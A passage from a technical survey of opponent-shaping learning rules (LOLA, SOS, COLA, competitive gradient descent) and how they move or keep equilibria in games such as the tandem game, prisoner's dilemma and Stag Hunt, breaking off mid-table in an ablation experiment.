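| LOLA, restated with all three terms | (1 − 2α)/(1 − 4α) | 1.33 | 0.44 |

With all three terms, the total force grows without limit as α approaches 1/4. When α is small, the mean loss is about 2α, so a small enough α makes it negligible. Letcher and colleagues reject a small α because learning would become correspondingly slow, but that objection applies only if the step size has to equal the look-ahead rate. A player could keep a large step size and shrink only the look-ahead rate, though this would also shrink any benefit the indirect term brings in other games.

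The Cooperative AI Foundation's *The Sweeping Powers of Model-Free Opponent Shaping* describes the points LOLA reaches in this game as unstable. They are not equilibria, but LOLA learners return to them after a disturbance. At α = 0.1, each round of learning removes 24% of the gap between x + y and 4/3.

### Why both riders lose

Suppose both players start at x = y = 1/2 and player 1 considers pushing harder by 0.01. This has almost no direct effect on its loss, because the direct gradient is zero. But player 1 predicts that player 2 will ease off by 0.002 in response, which would lower player 1's loss by 0.004, so pushing harder looks worthwhile. Player 2 makes the same calculation, so neither eases off and the total force rises.

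At the new resting point, each player predicts in every round that the other will reduce its force by 0.067, but the other's force does not change. LOLA does not use this error to correct later predictions, so the players repeat it indefinitely. Either player could lower its own loss from 0.44 to 0.33 by reducing its force by 1/3 while the other's force stayed the same.

If player 2 really were a naive learner, player 1 would benefit from the same rule. With α and the step size both at 0.1, x + y would settle at 1.125, while player 1's force would rise by 0.025 a round and player 2's would fall by the same amount. Player 1's loss would keep falling and player 2's would keep rising. Letcher and colleagues call LOLA's behaviour "arrogant" because each player acts as though the other will give way.

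Letcher attributes the failure to two false assumptions, that the rival is naive and that it responds at once to a strategy it has not yet seen. He tested the first in a close variant of the tandem game, with losses (x + y)²/2 − 10x and (x + y)²/2 − 10y and α = 0.05. Each player's loss is 0 at the balanced equilibrium but about 3 when both use LOLA. When each player instead predicted that the other would use LOLA, the loss fell by only a fifth, to about 2.4, partly because each rival was in fact one level more sophisticated than LOLA. Other repairs keep the model of the rival unchanged and limit the indirect term near an equilibrium.

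Economists have long studied players who act on a belief about how a rival will respond. Calderone (2023), in *Consistent Conjectural Variations Equilibrium*, traces the idea to the 1920s and notes its use in models of oligopolies and electricity markets. In a conjectural variations equilibrium, each player's strategy is optimal given such a belief. The original LOLA's resting point in the tandem game is an equilibrium of this kind. At α = 0.1, each player believes that the other will reduce its force by 0.2 for every extra unit the player applies, and neither sees a reason to change when the total force is 1.25. Fiez and colleagues point out that, in general, LOLA's resting points need not be Nash or Stackelberg equilibria. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other gives its best reply.

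### When moving the resting point helps

Leaving an equilibrium does not always make the players worse off. At an equilibrium, a small change in a player's own strategy has almost no effect on its payoff, so whether the player gains depends on which way its rival moves.

In a symmetric game where each player has one parameter, let m be the mixed second derivative of each player's payoff, and let e be the effect on a player's payoff of a unit increase in its rival's parameter. At a symmetric equilibrium, the indirect term pushes both parameters by αme. If the equilibrium is stable for naive learners, both parameters settle a little way in the direction of that push. Each player's payoff then changes by e times its rival's movement. This change has the same sign as me², and so as m. For small α, both players therefore gain if m is positive and lose if it is negative.

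In the tandem game m is −2, since a rider has less reason to push when the other pushes harder. Economists call such choices strategic substitutes. For the opposite case, strategic complements, suppose player 1 receives −x² + xy + 2y and player 2 receives −y² + xy + 2x. Here m is 1, since each player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where both receive 0. With all three terms and α = 0.1, the players settle at x = y = 0.2 and both receive 0.4. Each raises its effort to encourage the other, and both benefit even though neither plays its best reply.

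Both players can also gain in an asymmetric game. Letcher changed the losses in the xy game to xy − y and −xy + x. Each added term depends only on the other player's parameter, so the direct gradients are unchanged and the equilibrium is still x = y = 0, with a loss of 0 for both players. But the game is no longer zero-sum. At α = 0.1, two learners using all three terms settle at about x = −0.08 and y = 0.12, where their losses are about −0.12 and −0.07. Player 2 raises y to induce player 1 to lower x, and player 1 benefits from the higher y.

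The same device stops the indirect term from moving the resting point in the tandem game. Subtracting 2y from player 1's loss and 2x from player 2's gives both players the loss (x + y)² − 2(x + y). This is a common-payoff game, so the indirect term is zero at x + y = 1 and LOLA learners stay there. Naive learners have the same gradients in the original and altered games, so they follow the same path in both. A game's equilibria and the behaviour of naive learners therefore don't determine whether the indirect term will move the resting point. That depends on how each player's loss changes with the other's strategy, which a naive learner's gradient leaves out.

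### Equilibria at the edge of the range

The argument so far concerns equilibria where the direct gradients are zero. At many others, a probability is at the edge of its range, 0 or 1, and the direct gradient points outwards. Suppose moving inwards would lower player 1's payoff by c per unit of change. The anticipation and indirect terms are both proportional to α, and together they cannot exceed αK, where K bounds the products of derivatives they contain. If α is below c/K, the full gradient still points outwards and player 1 does not move. Because the derivatives change smoothly, the full gradient also points outwards a short distance inside the edge, so players who start nearby return to it. If this holds for every player, a small enough indirect term cannot move the players away from the equilibrium.

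How small α must be depends on the game. In a version of the ultimatum game that Hutter studied, a proposer offers to split $10 either equally or with $8 for itself and $2 for the responder. The responder always accepts an equal split but may reject an unequal one, in which case both get nothing. In one equilibrium, the proposer always makes the unequal offer and the responder always accepts it.

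At that point, an extra unit of acceptance probability is worth $2 to the responder. Its indirect term is −24α, because rejecting more often would give the proposer a reason to offer equal splits, and its anticipation term is 6α. The full gradient is therefore 2 − 18α, so the responder keeps accepting if α is below 1/9. Above that, it would start rejecting $2 to try to get offers of $5 later. Hutter computed the players' gradients across the range of strategies with a look-ahead rate of 1 and found this kind of reversal. In part of the range, the responder's full gradient favoured accepting less often, although its direct gradient always favoured accepting.

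The way a player represents its probabilities also matters. Hutter's players, like many learning systems, used a sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability strictly between 0 and 1. As the proposer's probability of an equal offer approaches 0, the sigmoid flattens and the proposer's learning steps change its strategy less and less. The responder's two corrections shrink with the square of that slope, while its direct term does not. For any fixed α, the direct term therefore dominates when the probability is close enough to 0.

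### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Mutual defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma is an equilibrium of this kind, since cooperating is strictly costly. With the payoffs used so far, both corrections are zero, as shown earlier. To see how far this depends on the payoffs, write R for the payoff from mutual cooperation, S for cooperating against a defector, T for defecting against a cooperator and P for mutual defection. If the players cooperate with probabilities x₁ and x₂, then

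V₁ = R x₁x₂ + S x₁(1 − x₂) + T (1 − x₁)x₂ + P (1 − x₁)(1 − x₂)

and the mixed second derivative is R − S − T + P. With R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, this is −1 + 3 − 0 − 2 = 0.

The exact zero comes from these payoffs, in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other does. Another common set, R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1, gives −1. The indirect term then pushes a player further towards defection, because a rival loses less by cooperating against a defector than against a cooperator.

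Lowering T to 3.5 changes the mixed derivative to +0.5, so the indirect term favours cooperation. But at mutual defection the direct term is −1 and the two corrections together contribute only 0.75α, so α would have to exceed 4/3 for the players to start cooperating. The threshold is much lower when a player gains far more from the other's cooperation than it loses by cooperating. For example, with R = 100, S = −1, T = 100.1 and P = 0, an α of 0.012 is enough.

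Repeating the game does not by itself make the indirect term useful. Letcher notes that if players cannot make their moves depend on earlier rounds, the repeated game's payoff is the one-shot payoff divided by 1 − γ. The mixed derivative is divided by the same number, so if it is zero in the one-shot game, it is also zero in the repeated game. In that case, the indirect term becomes useful only when a player's strategy responds to the other's moves, as the reciprocal strategies described earlier do.

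Such strategies also leave mutual defection less protected from the indirect term than it was in the one-shot game. If both players always defect, neither ever uses its probability p of cooperating after the other has cooperated. Changing p doesn't affect a player's payoff, so the direct term for p is zero and even a small indirect term can move it. In a long game without discounting, that indirect term is 4α under the usual formula, which predicts the rival's step without keeping probabilities between 0 and 1. The term pushes each player to become more reciprocal, but whether the pair then reaches cooperation depends on the basins of attraction of the different equilibria.

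Players can respond to each other's moves without memory. Hutter also let players of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma predict each other's move and make their own depend on the prediction. Each player had to ignore the other with a probability of at least 0.001, to prevent an endless chain of predictions about predictions. Naive learners still learned to defect, but pairs of learners that accounted for each other's learning reliably reached mutual cooperation.

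## Update rules that keep the indirect term without losing the equilibrium

LOLA learners leave the tandem game's equilibria because the indirect term is still nonzero there. Letcher and colleagues restored the equilibria by shrinking the term as the players approach a fixed point. Willi and colleagues tested whether LOLA fails because it models other LOLA learners as naive. They kept the term at full strength and corrected each player's prediction of its rival, but this did not restore the equilibria.

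### Stable Opponent Shaping

Letcher and colleagues multiply the indirect term by a number p between 0 and 1 and leave the direct and anticipation terms alone. The rule is LookAhead when p = 0 and LOLA with all three terms when p = 1. A constant p between these values reduces LOLA's deviation from equilibrium but doesn't remove it. In the tandem game with α = 0.1, every equilibrium has a total force x + y of 1, but the total settles at 1.33 under LOLA and would settle at 1.14 with p fixed at 1/2. Their rule, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), therefore computes a new p at every step.

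Let D be the vector of all the players' direct terms, G the vector of their LookAhead gradients, and I the vector of their indirect terms at full strength. The players minimise losses, so they step against G + pI. SOS computes two upper limits on p and uses the smaller one:

- p₁ keeps the update pointing broadly the same way as LookAhead. If G · I is zero or positive, p₁ = 1. Otherwise p₁ is a|G|²/|G · I| or 1, whichever is smaller, where a is a constant between 0 and 1.
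- p₂ shrinks the indirect term near a resting point. If |D| is below a threshold b, also between 0 and 1, then p₂ = |D|². Otherwise p₂ = 1.

In the tandem game, LOLA learners stop at a point where LookAhead would keep moving. With p₁, players cannot do this, because the indirect term can cancel at most a fraction a of the LookAhead step.

The table shows each player's gradient in the tandem game with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, the values that Letcher and colleagues used. A positive gradient makes a player push less.

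| x + y | LookAhead gradient | Indirect term at full strength | p | SOS gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1 | −1.0 |
| 4/3 | 0.53 | −0.53 | 0.5 | 0.27 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | −0.44 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 1.01 | 0.016 | −0.40 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 |

When the riders push too little, the indirect term points the same way as the LookAhead update, and SOS uses all of it. At the point where LOLA settles, SOS halves the term, which is enough to move the riders back towards the equilibria. Close to an equilibrium, SOS is almost identical to LookAhead.

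All players use the same p, which depends on everyone's gradients. If only one player uses SOS, it must therefore know its rival's gradients, but exact LOLA already requires that.

### What the guarantees cover

The theorems for SOS concern stable fixed points, where every direct term is zero and, after any small displacement, the direct gradients taken together do not push the players further in the direction of that displacement. In symbols, uᵀHu ≥ 0 for every displacement u, where H is the matrix of derivatives of D. The equilibrium of matching pennies is a stable fixed point, even though naive learners spiral away from it. In the game where both players receive xy, the origin is a Nash equilibrium but not a stable fixed point. It is a strict saddle, meaning that H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part.

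Letcher and colleagues proved that, when α is small enough, players using SOS converge to a stable fixed point if they start close enough to it, and almost never converge to a strict saddle if they start at random near it. They also proved that, for such α, all the direct terms are zero wherever SOS converges. LookAhead also converges locally to stable fixed points and avoids strict saddles.

The convergence proof depends on the square in p₂ = |D|². Near a stable fixed point, the direct and anticipation terms shrink in proportion to the players' distance from it, while the scaled indirect term shrinks with the square of that distance. The indirect term therefore does not affect whether small displacements grow or die out, so SOS is stable wherever LookAhead is. If p shrank only in proportion to |D|, the indirect term would stay comparable in size to the other two however close the players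 came to the fixed point.

The proofs require losses that are three times continuously differentiable and an invertible H at the point in question. The bound on α depends on the game, and the theorems give no method for finding it. They also don't establish how far from a stable fixed point a player can start and still converge, or which one it will reach if there are several.

Some resting points are neither stable fixed points nor strict saddles. In an earlier example, naive learners settled at a point where player 1's payoff was at its lowest. With a small enough α, SOS learners that start nearby settle there too, because SOS keeps all the resting points of naive learning.

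The convergence theorem does not cover the tandem game, because H is not invertible there. The game's equilibria form a line, and players moved along it by a disturbance have no incentive to return. This did no harm in the simulations, where SOS reached an average loss of 0, compared with 4/9 for LOLA.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Letcher and colleagues used α = 1 and γ = 0.96, with initial probabilities of cooperating scattered around 1/2. Over 300 runs, SOS and LOLA learners mostly learned tit-for-tat, with losses close to 1 a round, and their final strategies were almost identical. LookAhead and naive learners mostly defected. SOS differs from LookAhead only in the scaled indirect term, so the comparison is good evidence that influence on the rival's learning produced the cooperation.

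In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces imitations of some data and another tries to tell them from the real data. In experiments, networks trained with either LOLA or SOS learned the right distribution, but those trained with LOLA often drifted away from it after 8,000 to 10,000 steps, while those trained with SOS did not.

### Higher-order LOLA

SOS prevents the loss of equilibrium but doesn't explain why it happens. It also remained unclear whether assuming naive rivals was the cause, because each player in Letcher's earlier test was still one level more sophisticated than its rival expected. A proper test has to remove that mismatch.

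Foerster and colleagues had already defined higher-order LOLA, in which a player expects its rival to use the order below its own. They found that a player gained nothing further by using it against LOLA in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues were interested in what happens when both players keep raising the order. Suppose f₁ and f₂ are the two players' updates at one order. At the next order they are

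F₁ = −α ∂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁

F₂ = −α ∂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

where L₁ and L₂ are the losses. Both derivatives take into account that the rival's update depends on the player's own strategy, and this is where the indirect term comes in. Setting f₁ = f₂ = 0 gives naive learning, the next order is exact LOLA, and so on.

If the updates converge as the order rises, Willi and colleagues call the limit infinite-order LOLA. At the limit, raising the order changes nothing, so F₁ = f₁ and F₂ = f₂:

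f₁ = −α ∂L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)/∂θ₁

f₂ = −α ∂L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)/∂θ₂

The consistency equations must hold at every pair of strategies. When they do, each player shapes its rival's learning while correctly predicting the rival's update, including the rival's attempt to shape the player's learning in return. Willi and colleagues proved that infinite-order LOLA satisfies the equations if the updates and their derivatives converge as the order increases.

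The updates do not always converge as the order increases. In the tandem game with α = 1, the update at order n is 2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + x + y), and its first term doubles with every order. Working through the recursion for other values of α shows that the updates converge only if α is below 3/8. Raising the order also takes more computation, because each new order requires higher derivatives of the losses.

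### Learning consistent updates

Consistent LOLA, or COLA, solves the consistency equations directly. Willi and colleagues represent f₁ and f₂ with two neural networks, which take both players' parameters and return an update for each player. They draw pairs of strategies at random, measure how far the two sides of each equation differ, and adjust the networks to reduce this difference, which is called the consistency loss. Once the loss stops falling, they freeze the networks and use them to train the players. The method needs no derivatives of the players' losses higher than second order.

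The table gives average consistency losses for LOLA, higher-order LOLA (sixth order in the tandem game, fourth in matching pennies) and COLA. The figures can be compared within a row but not between games.

| Game | α | LOLA | Higher-order LOLA | COLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tandem | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.000002 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Tandem | 0.3 | 2.61 | 0.66 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Tandem | 0.5 | 12.81 | 12.35 | below 10⁻¹² |
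| Tandem | 1 | 128 | 131,072 | below 10⁻¹² |
| Matching pennies | 1 | 0.000009 | 0.000000004 | 0.000003 |
| Matching pennies | 10 | 0.06 | 6.56 | 0.002 |

Below a certain look-ahead rate, which differs between games, raising the order makes the predictions more accurate, and higher-order LOLA and COLA find nearly the same updates. Above that rate, raising the order makes the predictions worse, and COLA is the only one of the three methods that stays close to consistent.

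COLA does much worse in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. At α = 0.03 its consistency loss was 0.16, compared with 0.002 for ordinary LOLA. At α = 1 it was 1.06, far below the 381 of fourth-order LOLA but still well above zero. Results from this game are therefore weak evidence of what truly consistent players would do.

### Why consistency does not save the equilibrium

The tandem game is simple enough to solve the consistency equations by hand. Willi and colleagues found two solutions in which the players' updates are linear in x and y. Under one of them, learning diverges. Under the other, it converges for every α, and the players come to rest at

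x + y = (1 + √(1 + 8α)) / 2

This is greater than 1 for every positive α. The mean loss at that point is exactly 2α, compared with 0 at the game's equilibria. With α = 0.1, the total force is 1.17 and the mean loss is 0.2, about half of what exact LOLA produces.

Willi and colleagues also proved that no linear solution, for any α, keeps more than one of the game's infinitely many equilibria. COLA's networks, which are not restricted to linear updates, also failed to recover the equilibria in the paper's experiments. Whether some nonlinear solution would keep them is still open, but one counterexample shows that consistency does not guarantee that a solution keeps the equilibria.

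Mistaken beliefs about the rival's learning rule therefore cannot fully explain LOLA's failure. At the consistent resting point with α = 0.1, each rider correctly predicts that the other will stay put, which LOLA riders get wrong. Each also correctly predicts that the other's update would fall by about 0.15 for every extra unit of force. At x + y = 1, this expected drop is enough to make both push harder, as LOLA riders do. Consistency also does not correct LOLA's timing error, since a real rival responds only one step later.

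The corrected predictions do help in another way. Willi and colleagues studied the game with losses xy and −xy and proved that LOLA and SOS both diverge when α is above 1. The only linear solution to the consistency equations converges to the equilibrium for every α, and each step multiplies the squared distance from it by

(1 + α²) / (1 + 2α²)²

The factor is 0.97 at α = 0.1 and 0.22 at α = 1, so larger steps make learning faster. In the tandem game, COLA also converged at α = 0.8, where LOLA, higher-order LOLA and SOS did not. But by the formula above, the riders then settle at a total force of 1.86 with a mean loss of 1.6, a bad enough outcome that the wider convergence helps them little.

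High look-ahead rates gave better outcomes in other games. In the ultimatum game, all the methods reached the unequal split at low rates, and only COLA consistently reached the equal one at high rates. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all of them learned to defect at α = 0.03. At α = 1, LOLA and SOS learned tit-for-tat, while COLA learned what Willi and colleagues describe as a similar but noisier strategy. COLA players still came close to the best possible total payoff, so they cooperate with each other, but this result doesn't establish whether either would reliably punish a rival who defects.

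### Competitive gradient descent

Training networks to solve the consistency equations would be unnecessary if infinite-order LOLA had a simple formula. Schäfer and Anandkumar (2019), in *Competitive Gradient Descent*, appeared to have found one. At each step of their method, the players solve a small local game. With one parameter each, player 1 chooses its step Δθ₁ to minimise

(∂L₁/∂θ₁) Δθ₁ + (∂²L₁/∂θ₁∂θ₂) Δθ₁Δθ₂ + (∂L₁/∂θ₂) Δθ₂ + Δθ₁²/(2α)

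and player 2 solves the corresponding problem. The last term discourages large steps, for which the approximation would be poor. The players then take the steps that form the local game's Nash equilibrium.

Schäfer and Anandkumar noted that a series can approximate this equilibrium. The first approximation is each player's best step if the other stays still. The next is its best step if the other expects it to stay still, and further approximations add more layers of prediction. They said the series would recover higher-order LOLA. If it did, the complete method would equal infinite-order LOLA and solve the consistency problem in one formula.

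Willi and colleagues proved that it recovers higher-order LookAhead instead, just as the first-order version is ordinary LookAhead. In a Nash equilibrium, each player takes the other's step as given. When player 1 minimises the expression above, it treats Δθ₂ as a constant, so the term (∂L₁/∂θ₂) Δθ₂ has no effect on its choice. That term would produce an indirect term if Δθ₂ depended on θ₁. More layers of prediction therefore help the players anticipate each other's steps but do not add the indirect term.

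The confusion is understandable, because Schäfer and Anandkumar focused on zero-sum games, where the original LOLA and LookAhead have the same gradient. The difference shows up in games that are not zero-sum. In the tandem game, competitive gradient descent multiplies the distance between x + y and 1 by (1 − 2α)/(1 + 2α) each round, so it converges to an equilibrium for any α. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learns mutual defection, even at α = 1.

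A rule without an indirect term also converges for every step size α in the game with losses xy and −xy, where each of its steps divides the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1 + α². COLA converges faster in this game, but its wide range of convergence is not evidence that influencing a rival stabilises learning.

Ma, Letcher and colleagues (2021), in *Polymatrix Competitive Gradient Descent*, extended the method to any number of players by modelling the interaction of each pair. Their update multiplies the vector of direct terms by a matrix, so it is zero wherever those terms are zero. They proved that, with a small enough step size, it converges from nearby starting points to any local Nash equilibrium where H is invertible. The limit on the step size depends on the symmetric part of H, which reflects the players' common interests, and not on how strongly their interests conflict.

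### The price of fading out influence

Of these rules, only SOS both uses the indirect term and provably keeps the stable fixed points. It does this by phasing the term out as the players approach those points. Near a fixed point, SOS players therefore make almost no use of their influence on each other's learning, even if it could benefit them.

SOS can leave players worse off than LOLA does. In the earlier game where each player's effort makes the other's more worthwhile, two LOLA learners gain 0.4 each by leaving the equilibrium. Under SOS, they would return to it and gain nothing. The gain they miss is almost as large as the loss of 4/9 that SOS spares the tandem riders.

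Fading can also trap players at a poor equilibrium when a better one exists. Letcher and colleagues chose a small threshold, b = 0.1, for the repeated prisoner's dilemma so that the indirect term would not fade too early and leave the players at a poor resting point. This does not always work. Qiao and colleagues report that SOS, LOLA and competitive gradient descent all tend to settle at the Stag Hunt equilibrium where each player receives 1, rather than the one where each receives 4. An SOS player can still influence which equilibrium the pair reaches, but only before the direct gradients become small.

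## Which of several equilibria learning reaches

Many games have several equilibria that attract learners, and the players may all prefer the same one. A standard example is Stag Hunt. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) describes it as a choice between a risky action and a safe one. Two players who hunt a stag together get 4 each, but a player who hunts it alone gets 0. A player who goes for a hare gets 3 whatever the other does. The game has an equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both go for hares. Both equilibria are at the edge of the range of strategies, so a small enough indirect term leaves them in place, though it can still change which one the players reach.

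### What local convergence leaves open

Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, prove that naive learners converge to a stable equilibrium if they start close enough to it. They call an equilibrium π* stable if, at every nearby set of strategies π, the players' gradients taken together point towards π*. This means that v(π) · (π − π*) < 0, where v(π) lists all the players' gradients. The learners may have only noisy estimates of their gradients, and small enough steps bring the probability of convergence as close to 1 as desired.

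Under stronger conditions, the speed of convergence can also be bounded. If the pull towards the equilibrium grows at least in proportion to the distance from it, players who estimate their gradients from rewards alone can make the expected squared distance shrink in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes. If every player's equilibrium strategy is deterministic, a variant of the rule reaches the equilibrium exactly after finitely many updates. The variant adds up all past gradient steps before it moves the result back into the permitted range, so a few bad estimates cannot move the players away from the equilibrium.

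In Stag Hunt, these results apply to both equilibria. A player who switches to hare while the other hunts stag loses 1, and a player who switches to stag while the other hunts hare loses 3, so both equilibria are deterministic and strict. Each attracts learners that start nearby, but the theorems do not determine where a pair that starts between them will go.

Giannou and colleagues give two reasons why no general theorem could guarantee that learning reaches a particular equilibrium. First, a game may have several equilibria, or cycles that trap the players, so the outcome depends on the starting point. Second, the players' estimates are noisy, and a run of unlucky ones can carry them out of an equilibrium's basin of attraction however close to the equilibrium they started.

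The gap is wider in repeated games. In *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion*, Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues (2024) extend the local result to a family of gradient-like rules and to Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action. They show that if players are patient and remember enough rounds, almost any combination of payoffs permitted by the folk theorem is close to the payoffs of some equilibrium that attracts these learners from nearby. Local convergence therefore rules out very few of these combinations. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues suggest treating the relative size of an equilibrium's basin of attraction as the likelihood that learning will reach it, but they leave open what determines that size.

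### The border between basins in Stag Hunt

Let p and q be the probabilities that players 1 and 2 hunt the stag. Player 1's payoff is 4pq + 3(1 − p), and player 2's is 4pq + 3(1 − q). The three terms of player 1's gradient are

- direct: 4q − 3
- anticipation: 4α(4p − 3)
- indirect: 16αp

In the indirect term, each unit increase in p raises player 2's next step by 4α, and each unit increase in q raises player 1's payoff by 4p.

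Suppose first that both players are equally likely to hunt. Naive learners become more likely to hunt if they start above 3/4 and less likely if they start below it. The original LOLA, which uses both the direct and indirect terms, lowers this threshold to 3/(4 + 16α), which is 0.625 at α = 0.05. If both players start at 0.7, the direct term is −0.2, so naive learners move towards hares. The indirect term adds 0.56, so LOLA learners move towards the stag.

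When p and q differ, the sum of the two naive gradients is 4(p + q) − 6. So p + q rises if it is above 1.5 and falls if it is below, while the gap between p and q shrinks. The line p + q = 1.5 separates the basins, and the starting points that lead to joint hunting form a triangle in one corner of the square of possible strategies. The same calculation for the other rules, with small steps, gives these results at α = 0.05.

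| Rule used by both players | Border | Share of starting points that lead to joint hunting |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| LookAhead | p + q = 1.5 | 12.5% |
| LOLA, original | p + q = 1.25 | 28.1% |
| LOLA, all three terms | p + q = 1.29 | 25.5% |

The larger basin is due entirely to the indirect term. Anticipation alone does not move the threshold, and adding it to the indirect term undoes part of the enlargement, because players just below the old threshold expect each other to become less likely to hunt.

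The indirect term leaves both equilibria of the stag hunt where they were. When both players hunt the stag, the term pushes each player further in the direction it is already going. When both go for hares, the term is zero, because a player who never hunts the stag gains nothing from a partner who does. Fiez and colleagues made the general point in 2019 that LOLA's indirect term changes which starting points lead learners to a stable point.

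The hare equilibrium still has the larger basin at α = 0.05, and the two basins become equal in size at α = 1/8. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium has the larger basin. Peysakhovich and Lerer explain that this is often the safe equilibrium because a slight doubt about the partner is enough to make a player choose the safe action, which makes the partner more doubtful.

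The share of starting points that lead to each equilibrium depends on the learning rule as well as the payoffs. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (2014) computes the share that lead both players to hunt stag under replicator dynamics, in which an action's probability grows in proportion to both that probability and the action's payoff advantage. In a Stag Hunt where hunting stag is better only if the other player does so with probability above 2/3, the share is about 26.4%. Naive gradient steps on the probabilities would give 22.2% in the same game.

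There are other ways to move the border. Peysakhovich and Lerer gave players a share in each other's payoffs and proved that this enlarges the hunting basin. In the game above, if each player puts a weight of 1/6 on its partner's payoff and 5/6 on its own, the border is p + q = 1.25, the same as for LOLA at α = 0.05. LOLA players put no weight on each other's payoffs. Each hunts more often because its update uses a prediction that this will make its partner hunt more often. A learning rule can also move the border without referring to the other player. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (Martucci, Meylahn and colleagues, 2026) shows that slower policy updates alone can enlarge the basin of cooperation or of defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma without changing the equilibria.

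The indirect term can favour the worse equilibrium. Suppose a lone hunter gets 2 and a player who goes for a hare while the other hunts gets 0, while the payoffs for matching choices stay at 4 and 3. The direct term is now 5q − 1, so two naive learners with the same probability of hunting end up hunting together if that probability starts above 0.2. The indirect term is 5α(5p − 3), which is negative when the player's own probability of hunting, p, is below 0.6. A player who mostly goes for hares is now better off if its partner does the same, so it steers its partner that way. At α = 0.05 the threshold rises to 0.28, and the share of starting points that lead to joint hunting falls from 92% to 84%. Near the border between the two outcomes, each player pushes its partner towards the choice that helps it given its current strategy, even if both would be better off at the other equilibrium.

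### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the border between the basins of attraction depends on reciprocity. Suppose that, in a long game without discounting, each player cooperates with probability 0.45 after the other has cooperated and 0.05 after the other has defected. Naive learners that start with these probabilities end up at mutual defection. Their direct terms for the two probabilities are about −0.02 and −0.22, so both probabilities fall.

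At α = 0.1, the indirect terms are about +0.37 and −0.32. The first probability now rises and the second falls faster, so reciprocity, the difference between them, can pass 1/2, where cooperation becomes advantageous. The direct term then also pushes towards cooperation. Whether the pair settles on cooperation depends on the rest of the path, which is easier to study by simulation.

Foerster and colleagues ran that simulation in the 2018 paper that introduced LOLA. They trained 50 pairs of learners with exact gradients. The tit-for-tat rate was 81.0% for LOLA learners and 20.8% for naive learners. The mean reward per round was −1.06 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learning, where −1 is full cooperation and −2 is full defection. LOLA did somewhat worse with gradients estimated from samples of play, with a tit-for-tat rate of 66.4% and a mean reward of −1.17.

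The rewards are easier to interpret than the tit-for-tat rates. If a fifth of the naive pairs had ended in steady cooperation and the rest in defection, their mean reward would have been about −1.8. Their actual mean was −1.98, which implies that almost none cooperated steadily, so the 20.8% tit-for-tat rate cannot be the share of pairs that did.

The result held up when Lee and colleagues repeated the exact-gradient experiment in 2026, obtaining −1.04 for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners. They also tested a version of LOLA that has to estimate its partner's strategy from observed moves. On a scale where 0 is the worst self-play score among the methods compared and 1 is the best, this version scored 0.43 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.55 in repeated Stag Hunt. Naive learners scored 0.03 and 0.10, even though they had access to their partner's exact strategy.

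The original LOLA has no anticipation term, so its 2018 comparison with naive learning isolated the indirect term. But adding a term also changes the size of each update, and larger steps alone might move some pairs of learners from one equilibrium's basin of attraction into another's. Final rewards also provide little information about where the border between basins lies or which starting points lead to a different equilibrium under LOLA.

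### A theory of basin entry

In *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026) choose a target set of stable equilibria by an outside criterion, such as the highest payoffs, and ask how likely a learning rule is to bring the players near one of them within a fixed number of steps. "Near" means inside a ball around the equilibrium where the theorem of Giannou and colleagues guarantees convergence. This ball is usually smaller than the basin. In the first Stag Hunt above, the largest such ball around joint hunting covers 9.8% of the strategies, while the naive basin covers 12.5%.

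Shcherbinin and colleagues study Meta-MAPG, a learning rule that adds own-learning and peer-learning terms to the ordinary gradient. They write it as v + λM, where v is the ordinary gradient, M is the correction made up of the two added terms, and λ is its strength. At an equilibrium where the ordinary gradients are zero, the own-learning term is also zero, but the peer-learning term generally is not. They therefore expect the peer-learning term to select among equilibria.

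Their main proposition describes what happens near such an equilibrium when λ is small:

- The resting point moves by a distance at most proportional to λ.
- If an alignment condition holds, players near the new resting point approach it at a faster guaranteed rate.
- Under the same condition, the ball in which convergence is guaranteed has a larger radius.

The alignment condition requires that the average of the matrix of derivatives of M at the equilibrium and its transpose have only negative eigenvalues. This means that as the players move away from the equilibrium in any direction, the correction changes in a way that pushes them back. If the starting strategies are also more likely to fall in the enlarged ball than in the original one, the chance of reaching the target goes up.

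The basin can grow even when this condition fails. In the worked Stag Hunt, the indirect terms are 16αp and 16αq, so the matrix has 16α in both diagonal entries and its eigenvalues are positive, which violates the condition. At α = 0.05, the basin of joint hunting still more than doubles, and the ball with guaranteed convergence grows from 9.8% to 22.1% of the strategies. The basin grows because the correction points towards the corner, although it weakens as the players move away from it. The proposition also assumes that the equilibrium corresponds to finite parameter values. The Stag Hunt experiments use a sigmoid function for each probability, so hunting with certainty would require an infinite parameter. The experiments therefore test the general idea that peer learning selects the equilibrium more than they test the proposition.

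### Removing one term at a time

The central experiment compares four versions of the update from the same 100 random seeds. The table gives the share of runs that ended in cooperation (joint hunting in Stag Hunt), with 95% confidence intervals.

| Update | Stag Hunt | Repeated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
| With own learning only | 27% (19–36) | 8% (4–15) |
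| With peer learning only | 42% (33–52) | 32% (24–42) |
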